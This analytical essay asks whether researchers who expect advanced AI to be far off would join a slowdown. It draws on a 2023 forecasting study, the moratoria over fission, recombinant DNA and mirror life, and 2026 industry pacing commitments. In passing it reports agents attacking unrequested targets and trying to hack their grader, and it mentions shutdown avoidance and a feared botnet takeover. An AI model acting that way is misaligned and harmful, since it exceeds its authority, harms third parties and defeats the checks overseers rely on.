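If disagreement about danger came mostly from different expectations for the next few years, events would gradually settle it, and sceptics might join a pause once they had seen enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The eleven worried participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks they all read, debated online and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

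At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

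The participants then looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would reduce their disagreement. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

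A single event can raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk and still leave most of the gap in place. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, she raises her estimate to 3.4%, which is more than triple but still far below 20%. If it doesn't, she lowers her estimate to 0.4%. The sceptics said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour more seriously than theoretical arguments, but people can disagree about what a demonstration means. LeCun, for example, blamed the hacking of Hugging Face on bad engineering.

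The two sides also largely agreed about when AI would match people. Both thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which is a later milestone than the one most surveys use. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic might therefore accept a short timeline for advanced AI and still expect to have centuries to deal with the consequences.

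The project measured beliefs about risk, so it can't show how many sceptics would support a slowdown. Some of them considered even a 1% risk high. One thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as to a 25% chance. The sceptics' median estimate was only about an eighth of 1%, but these comments suggest that people who give low estimates of the danger aren't always relaxed about it.

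The two groups were small, and the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. One finding that could still matter for a pause is that, for both groups, a change of mind among their own peers would be one of the most informative events. If developers are similar, a respected sceptic who publicly supported slowing down might persuade other sceptics more than another warning from Amodei.

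### From answers to conduct

Choosing "somewhat slower" in a survey requires no sacrifice, but the director could lose her grants and her team if she joined a pause. Signing a public statement, as some AI company employees did in July 2026, takes more commitment than filling in an anonymous form, but signatories can still continue their work. Amodei and Hassabis would both prefer a universal pause, yet their companies are still training new models. Surveys could measure willingness to stop a little better if, instead of asking about global progress, they asked researchers whether they would halt a specified kind of work if the three leading companies had already stopped, and again if only one had.

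Surveys also tend to miss the people whose choices matter most. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the share of industry workers among respondents was only 61% of their share among non-respondents. Frontier developers keep much of their research secret, and an engineer who publishes nothing would not have been invited. A few hundred such people could decide whether a pause holds, but their answers would hardly affect an average based on thousands of academics.

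Even a strong correlation in a representative sample wouldn't show that timelines cause people to support or oppose a slowdown, because people may adjust their timelines to fit the work they have already chosen. The director may sincerely believe that advanced AI is thirty years away, but that belief also lets her continue work she enjoys without feeling guilty. A chief executive who needs investors has a reason to believe it is two years away. So does a safety researcher, whose job seems more important the closer the danger is. If people do adjust their timelines this way, new evidence about timing may lead them to find another justification for their work rather than to stop.

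Following the same people over time could help show whether their timelines shape their views on slowing down or serve to justify them. The Forecasting Research Institute already does this for forecasts. It asked 264 experts and superforecasters in 2025 and again in 2026 how large an impact AI would have by 2040, and about a quarter changed their answers by more than one point on a ten-point scale. If the institute also asked each time about timelines, danger and preferred pace of development, it could check whether people become more willing to slow down after their timelines shorten, or whether people who move to an AI company change their timelines afterwards.

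## What earlier scientific moratoria show

Scientists have asked each other to stop before. The people they asked had something to lose, so their responses are better evidence than survey answers. Physicists received such a request over nuclear fission in 1939, molecular biologists over gene splicing in 1974, and synthetic biologists over mirror-image bacteria in 2024. Each time, some of them thought the danger was remote or didn't exist.

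### Nuclear fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear bombs before anyone knew how to release nuclear energy. He realised in the early 1930s that if a particle striking an atom released two more, each of those could strike another atom, and the resulting chain reaction could be enormously powerful. By 1935 he wanted physicists to share dangerous results only among trusted laboratories. He predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought the reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind.

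In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms could split in two (fission). A chain reaction looked possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard wanted to keep such work secret from Germany, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls going with their colleague Isidor Rabi to ask why. Fermi said a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if it means they might die of it.

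By mid-March, groups at Columbia and in Paris had detected neutrons from fission, and German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority, and the Columbia physicists asked *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Szilard's circle then proposed a wider scheme in which laboratories would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals wouldn't print them. Cooperating groups in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

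The scheme nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists supported it, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep it secret, but he still drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing. Bohr and Fermi were therefore both prepared to hold back results because of a danger they considered remote.

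Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris group, refused to withhold its results. He and his colleagues believed that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that nuclear power stations would come much sooner. Weart lists other reasons for their refusal. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. The group feared that rivals would publish first, which would make it harder to raise money for nuclear power, and they couldn't believe that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They had also probably seen a news release that wrongly credited the Washington group with their discovery. In early April Joliot-Curie cabled that he would publish.

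Later that month his group estimated in *Nature* that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed in both countries.

Joliot-Curie's decision is good evidence that researchers with long timelines keep working, although the ordinary benefits of the work and distrust of rivals seem to have mattered at least as much as the timeline. The French distrusted their rivals partly because they wrongly thought laboratories everywhere were counting neutrons. Only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, so the French overestimated the risk of losing the credit if they stayed silent.

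His timeline was also correct only for the design physicists had in mind in 1939, which used tons of natural uranium and could never have produced a bomb. They hadn't yet seriously considered separating out the rare isotope uranium-235, and nobody had discovered plutonium, but within about a year physicists had identified both routes. The laboratory director who expects advanced AI in thirty years could make the same mistake if she bases her date on the one route she knows well.

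### From refusal to secrecy

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists kept publishing, and Szilard tried to persuade them to stop, one at a time. Early in 1940 he withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper. Turner had not realised that it described the easiest route to a bomb, through plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The head of their department eventually asked Fermi to keep the result secret. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and tried to build reactors with deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of.

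In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send fission papers to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject, without government help. Breit told authors he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that physicists were now "essentially on a war basis". He gave the war as his reason, not a new forecast of when a bomb would be possible.

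The American physicists agreed to stop publishing, which is much easier than stopping work. Many of them, including Fermi and Szilard, later helped build the atomic bomb.

### The German programme and Los Alamos

Germany's nuclear programme lost priority because a bomb looked too far away to affect the war. In December 1941, as the Russian campaign went badly, the authorities ordered an end to research that wouldn't produce results in time, and the army decided to hand its uranium project to a research council. Armaments minister Albert Speer asked about new weapons the following June, but the physicist Werner Heisenberg was sceptical, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites an estimate of 10 million marks for the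 whole nuclear programme. Germany spent about 200 times as much on the V-2 rocket.

Germany had little reason to race for a bomb that seemed far off, which supports the view that long timelines make restraint easier. But its scientists kept working on a reactor, which they expected to succeed and which would also have brought them closer to a bomb.

Some German nuclear scientists later claimed to have held back on principle. The Allies interned ten of them in an English country house in 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. After hearing about Hiroshima, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said that they could have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Erich Bagge called this absurd, at least as a description of the whole group, as Walker recounts in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*. Historians still argue about how hard the scientists tried. Walker thinks they did what they could with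 the resources they had. Popp and colleagues disagree, because nobody in the programme ever worked out properly how a bomb would function. They think a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if Germany had started a determined effort by mid-1940.

The Allies were racing to build an atomic bomb against a competitor that had largely dropped out. During the first few years of the war, the physicist Rudolf Peierls read German journals in Britain and found no sign of a crash programme, because too many leading scientists were publishing on other subjects. But the articles could have been a deception, and no careful intelligence officer would have relied on them. By 1944 the American project was also so large that it was unlikely to be abandoned.

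Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Los Alamos laboratory because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had given up, he asked to leave. In the decision rule's terms, f, the chance that a rival would build the bomb instead, had fallen almost to zero, so his reason for continuing had gone. Others who had joined for the same reason stayed. In the *Rotblat Account*, he says their most common explanation was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and others worried about their careers. But he thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

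Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race to build a bomb. The intelligence chief forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his example could hardly have influenced his colleagues at the time.

Los Alamos is strong evidence that people with short timelines are the ones who keep working. By 1944 the physicists there had little doubt that the bomb would work, according to CERN Courier, and many already feared a nuclear arms race after the war. The original reason for hurrying disappeared about seven months before the first test, and almost everyone kept working. But they were working for a government at war, and a mass resignation might only have delayed the bomb.

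### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial DNA with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He would then have put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, called him to object, and that autumn Berg postponed that part of the work, as Fredrickson (1991) describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

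Berg's unilateral pause didn't stop anyone else. New enzymes soon made it much easier to produce recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Laboratories began asking Stanford for plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA that can carry added genes. Some were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up two years earlier, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

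In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues therefore published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists throughout the world to join them in stopping two types of experiment. The first would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, or able to produce toxins, in ways not already found in nature. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently, such as a plasmid. The signatories also wanted colleagues to think carefully before combining other animal DNA with bacterial DNA, but didn't ask them to stop. They admitted the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

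Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the recombinant DNA moratorium was "universally observed", although many scientists protested. They helped to organise it, so they aren't neutral, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* supports their account. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama gave up experiments he had already begun. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, was angrier, partly because *Nature* had dropped a word from the letter calling for the moratorium, which made it seem to ban research he had been doing for years.

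About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They disagreed about whether there was any danger, and hardly anyone had data. James Watson, who had signed the original letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without strict categories of forbidden work. The virologist Andrew Lewis was the only member of his panel who wanted to delay animal-virus experiments until safer carriers for the DNA were available. When Anderson asked which members of another panel had experience with germs that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted they had too little. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation, which made them keener to show that they could govern themselves. In the final vote, only four or five people opposed the organisers' statement, including Watson and another signatory of the letter, Stanley Cohen.

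The new rules matched precautions to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest required researchers to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers on leaving, and microbes whose growth could be confined to the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including any with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

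The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. At the middle of three levels of biological containment, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The agency paid for the vast majority of this research, so it could cut off funding to anyone who ignored the rules. It didn't substantially relax the guidelines until the end of 1978.

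The sceptics turned out to be right about the danger. According to Berg and Singer, by 1995 researchers had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. Distillations reports that Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

This case shows that people who doubt a danger will sometimes stop anyway. It provides little evidence about timelines, because biologists could already do the experiments and were arguing about whether they were dangerous. The moratorium lasted only about seven months and did not affect most biology, which fits the argument that restraint is easier when people give up little. Scientists also knew that a meeting would soon review it. The director might well have joined a pause like that, but it was very different from an open-ended halt to her main project.

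### Mirror life

The mirror-life case is closer to the disagreement over AI, because biologists warned against making mirror bacteria long before anyone could make one. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

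In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the *Science* article "Confronting risks of mirror life" that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses that normally kill bacteria, so a mirror bacterium might evade both and spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that creating one was at least a decade away and would need major technical advances, but they still asked funders not to support attempts unless new evidence showed that mirror life would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself.

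Most of the signatories gave up little by agreeing not to make mirror bacteria. Few laboratories were trying to make them, and the signatories didn't ask for limits on simpler mirror-image molecules, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. In the decision rule, the ban took away only a tiny share k of their ordinary benefit. The case therefore supports the view that long timelines make restraint easier, at least when a ban covers only the final product.

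Later discussions were harder because they turned to the intermediate steps toward building a mirror cell. Scientists continued the debate at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life. One contested step is making a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the molecular machine that cells use to make proteins. It could produce useful medicines in large quantities, but it would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell.

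Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory has made mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on mirror-image molecules. He considers mirror organisms far beyond present abilities and sees large benefits in the molecular work. Researchers who think advanced AI is far away could argue for continuing in the same way, though Zhu would have to give up a good deal if the research were halted. When a final product is far off, it is easy to ban, but the work leading up to it can be hard to restrict. Nobody has yet had to abandon a nearly finished mirror bacterium, which would be a stronger test of restraint.

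### How well the cases fit AI

The precedents differ from AI in ways that mostly make AI harder to restrain:

| | Fission, 1939–40 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mirror bacteria | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Hopes of nuclear power | No products yet | Little, apart from mirror molecules | Large revenue already |
| Number of actors | A few laboratories | One research field | A few laboratories | Many companies, universities and states |
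| Banned step | Publishing fission results | Two listed types of experiment | Making a living mirror cell | Varies between proposals |
| Detection | Easy, since papers are public | Fairly easy, since biologists publish | Untested | Hard if companies use models only internally |

Commercial value probably matters most. The biologists of 1974 had no customers to lose. Recombinant DNA still had no practical applications at the time of Asilomar, and the number of products only began to grow steadily in the mid-1980s. Joliot-Curie's group, which refused to join a moratorium, is a better match for an AI company because it hoped to develop nuclear power and needed money for it.

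The earlier fields also had central points of control. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one editor at *Physical Review*, and most recombinant DNA researchers depended on one funding agency. AI companies pay for their own research and needn't publish it. Grace, who counts both cases as precedents for slowing AI, suggests a journal that would check results and record who made each discovery first without releasing the details. That might satisfy an academic like the director, who needs credit for her work, but it would do little for a company that has to sell products.

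A biologist in 1974 could tell from an experiment's ingredients whether it was forbidden, but a ban on superintelligence would depend on what a system can do, which its developers may not know until they have trained it. Limits on computing power would be easier to apply, but could fail to cover a new method that needs much less of it. Scientists can also fail to see where their own work leads. In June 1940, just before Breit's committee took control, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't connected it with fission. The director, who expects to see the signs of advanced AI in time, could make a similar error.

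Violations were easier to detect in biology partly because molecular biologists built their reputations by publishing, so a forbidden experiment was worth little to them unless they told people about it. An AI company can gain from a model it uses only internally, so an agreement among AI companies would need some way to check their internal work.

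## What happened when leading companies called for a slowdown in 2026

In 2026, some of the people asking for a slowdown ran the companies that would have to slow down, whereas Berg could postpone only his own experiments. The reactions of competitors and critics are the closest thing so far to a direct test of who keeps working when others hold back.

### From Davos to the second essay

At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured holding back if every competitor did the same. A week later Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would damage civilisation unless people intervened quickly and intelligently. He still thought stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and authoritarian countries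 would keep going even if every company in the democracies slowed down. He couldn't see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop.

In July, employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might improve too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Each company and country, they said, was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. By mid-September, 1,386 people had signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei.

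Some signatories added comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally, so the companies had to coordinate. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought that the effort could work only internationally and that doing it badly might make things worse. Laura Weidinger, a researcher at Google, wrote that if AI is going to be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. Someone who thinks advanced AI is far away could agree with her, though in most of the published comments, signatories stressed how fast AI is moving.

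Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business xAI, both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the end of the matter (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

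Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. He proposed a law to slow AI down and announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model.

### What each document commits its signers to

A promise to act alone is better evidence of willingness to slow down than a promise to act if others do, and both are better than asking a government to do something. The documents of 2026 contain far more requests than promises:

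| | What signers or companies promise to do alone | What depends on other companies | What they ask of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davos remarks, January | Nothing | Slowing down if everyone does | Nothing specific |
| Employee statement, July | Nothing | Nothing | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | The same evaluators at other companies, and talks with authoritarian states |
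| White House Accord, September | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Regular meetings to set standards | Nothing, though laws may eventually make sense |
| Amodei's second essay, November | A 14-day wait before using new models for AI research, and a delayed training run | Nothing new | A law with five elements, including a speed limit |

The July signatories asked only for the means to control the pace of AI development. If the US government had done everything they asked, the world would have been able to slow development, but no one would have decided to do so. Even the laboratory director could have supported that, because it would not have restricted her work.

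In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training methods. None of this slows AI down, but it could shorten the time before rivals notice a broken promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that time is one of the factors that determine whether pacing survives. Amodei's other two steps were agreement among companies in democratic countries, and then agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He probably meant competition law, which can forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

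The Accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Its signers should monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, keep them from hacking into other systems, and have other people check that these controls work. It creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding". Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies agreed in early December on dates for carrying it out. By the end of 2026, they are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls. A month later they should have minimum standards in place and aim to hold a first board committee meeting. The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish any of their work.

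In the second essay, Amodei calls for much stronger laws, which would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. They would also impose a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. His fifth proposal would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

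Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition depends on Anthropic's own judgement rather than its rivals' behaviour, and it is vaguer than the promise the company dropped in February, which included a specific trigger.

A promise that rivals could act on would be more specific. OpenAI could say, for example, that it will train nothing more capable than its current model from the day Anthropic and Google DeepMind do the same, for as long as evaluators confirm they are keeping to it. Neither the July statement nor the Accord contains such a promise. Amodei's plan for coordination comes closest, but it needs help from an administration that prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as the vice president explained on the day of the Accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order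 and industry accord*).

### Why Amodei favoured slowing down in 2026 but not in 2023

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world, deceive people to any significant extent or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of evidence about what can go wrong, and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

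This accounts for how much safer a delay would make the technology, which the decision rule left out. In the example, a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,200 and advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing one, so the expected loss is 120. If the whole field waits a year and safety researchers use the time to cut the risk to 9%, the expected loss falls by 12. A developer who gives up 1 in ordinary benefit and values the prize at 5 less because it comes a year later is still 6 better off. If the researchers learn nothing useful, he is 6 worse off.

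So the director could say about 2026 what Amodei says about 2023. She thinks researchers won't learn much about controlling advanced AI from experiments on today's language models. If only a tenth of what they learned applied, a year's delay would lower the expected loss by 1.2, hardly more than the ordinary benefit she would give up. She could be as frightened of advanced AI as Amodei is and still think a pause premature. To persuade her, someone would need to show that current models are already similar enough to the dangerous ones to be worth studying. A forecast that advanced AI will arrive sooner wouldn't be enough if she expected it to come through a different approach.

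Amodei's change of mind is fairly good evidence that people become more willing to slow down when dangerous systems seem close. But a shorter timeline can't explain the whole change. In January he already thought powerful AI could be one to two years away, yet he called a substantial slowdown untenable. He gives two reasons for changing his mind by September. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance.

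The change also came late by his own account. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had worked on AI since 2014 and expected powerful systems soon, yet he still needed this much evidence to be persuaded. Sceptics who wait for similar evidence may have very little time left to act on it.

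In November he still rejected a complete halt, but he had come to accept a slowdown small enough for the democracies to keep their lead.

### Who objected, and why

The objections to the calls for a slowdown had little in common. Some critics thought advanced AI was distant or harmless, some feared rivals or concentrated power, and some distrusted the people making the calls. Others wanted a slowdown but thought Amodei was offering too little of one.

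LeCun rejected a slowdown in October partly because he thinks current AI isn't clever enough to threaten anyone, although most of his argument was about danger rather than how far away advanced AI is. Gary Marcus has similar doubts about language models but wants regulation, though his remarks date from 2025 and so weren't a response to Amodei. People with a low opinion of today's AI can therefore support or oppose restraint. Moshe Vardi may be another example of a skeptic who supports it, since he signed the 2023 pause letter while denying that doomsday was upon us. The three differ more clearly about how much harm AI could do, or is already doing, than about when it will match people.

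Jensen Huang of Nvidia expects AGI fairly soon and signed the Accord even though he doubts that AGI is dangerous. Basu reports that Huang, sitting beside Trump at the White House, said that trust and innovation don't conflict and that "safety is how trust is earned". This fits the argument that people will accept restrictions that barely affect them even if they see no danger. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that train frontier models. Audits don't reduce the number of chips those companies buy, but a real slowdown might.

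Anthropic itself has made the best-known argument against one company stopping alone. It said that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes 2026, a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The Trump administration worries about rival countries instead. According to Basu, Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. On the day of the Accord, he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he thinks will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and ordered federal agencies to call it "super intelligence". People who talk this way hardly expect AI to remain a minor technology for decades, so long timelines can't explain the government's reluctance to impose a slowdown.

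**Concentration of power.** Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry decide its own speed, and thinks the right response to Amodei's warnings is to stop entrusting him with so much power. Ball gave a related warning in his debate with Tegmark, that a ban would give some officially approved group a monopoly.

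Foreign developers and makers of open-weight models could raise the same objection. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice commercial advantage or the United States' lead, but a company in Paris or Beijing that is trying to catch up may have little reason to help preserve that lead. A waiting period would also be hard to apply to an open-weight model, since anyone who had downloaded it could use it for AI research straight away. Neither the French company Mistral nor Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, signed the Accord, but it was an agreement between the White House and American companies, so their absence is little evidence of what they would accept. Meta, which used to be the best-known American maker of open-weight models, did sign. Its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had already signed the July statement, commenting that AI was close to exceeding the best people on almost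 every measure of intelligence.

Karpf also questioned Anthropic's motive, pointing out that it was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. In the newsletter version of his argument, *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the sale. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later.

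Only some kinds of slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead. The leader stays ahead if every company must wait the same number of days before using a new model. But if the rule blocks models above a certain capability, the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait while the others catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. Amodei proposes both kinds of rule, so self-interest can explain only part of his plan.

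Karpf's objection to the evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them severely. In November, Amodei asked for something closer to this, a government power to block companies from releasing a model and from training it or using it internally. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic risks little more than embarrassment if it ignores its evaluators.

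None of Karpf's arguments depends on when advanced AI will arrive. A reader who accepts them all could want governments to control the companies whether they expect it in 2028 or in 2080.

Some of the sharpest critics think that Amodei proposes too little and that the danger is closer or greater than he believes. Lifland and his colleagues believe that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think an international agreement is probably necessary, and they complain that Amodei's second essay barely mentions one. They would also rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than rely on rules that require judging whether each model is safe.

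In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic's strategy. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz thinks the company has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which encourages everyone else to race. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even the safety practices at the "top" are far from adequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company that isn't in the lead can still influence the others, though less strongly.

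Mowshowitz and Amodei both oppose a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and both want companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have complied with every regulation. They also agree that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

Very few of these objections rest on the belief that advanced AI is far away. But they come from people who write essays, run companies or advise presidents, and a university researcher who thought the debate irrelevant to her work would have had no reason to say so publicly.

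### What the companies did

The clearest change by early December was that outsiders could see more of what went on inside the companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations, including METR, and described the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

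Training changed much less. Anthropic delayed its next model's training by at least six weeks to strengthen security and improve alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). Amodei said publicly that no specific incident or concern had caused the delay, Ortutay reports. He described six weeks as "very substantial", and the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

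The effect of a delay depends on what work continues in the meantime. Anthropic delayed one large training run but didn't stop its research, so its engineers can keep improving the methods that the run will use. In the model that Lifland and his colleagues use, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although they think this estimate is slightly too low. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR found, six weeks of progress makes those tasks about 27% longer, while two or three days makes them between 1% and 2% longer.

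Lifland gives estimates for the waiting periods too:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians of very wide distributions. They assume that companies apply the waiting period throughout rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait only as an experiment. The 60-to-90-day estimate also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the estimates suggest that a modest rule about how companies use new models could do more than a conspicuous delay to a single model.

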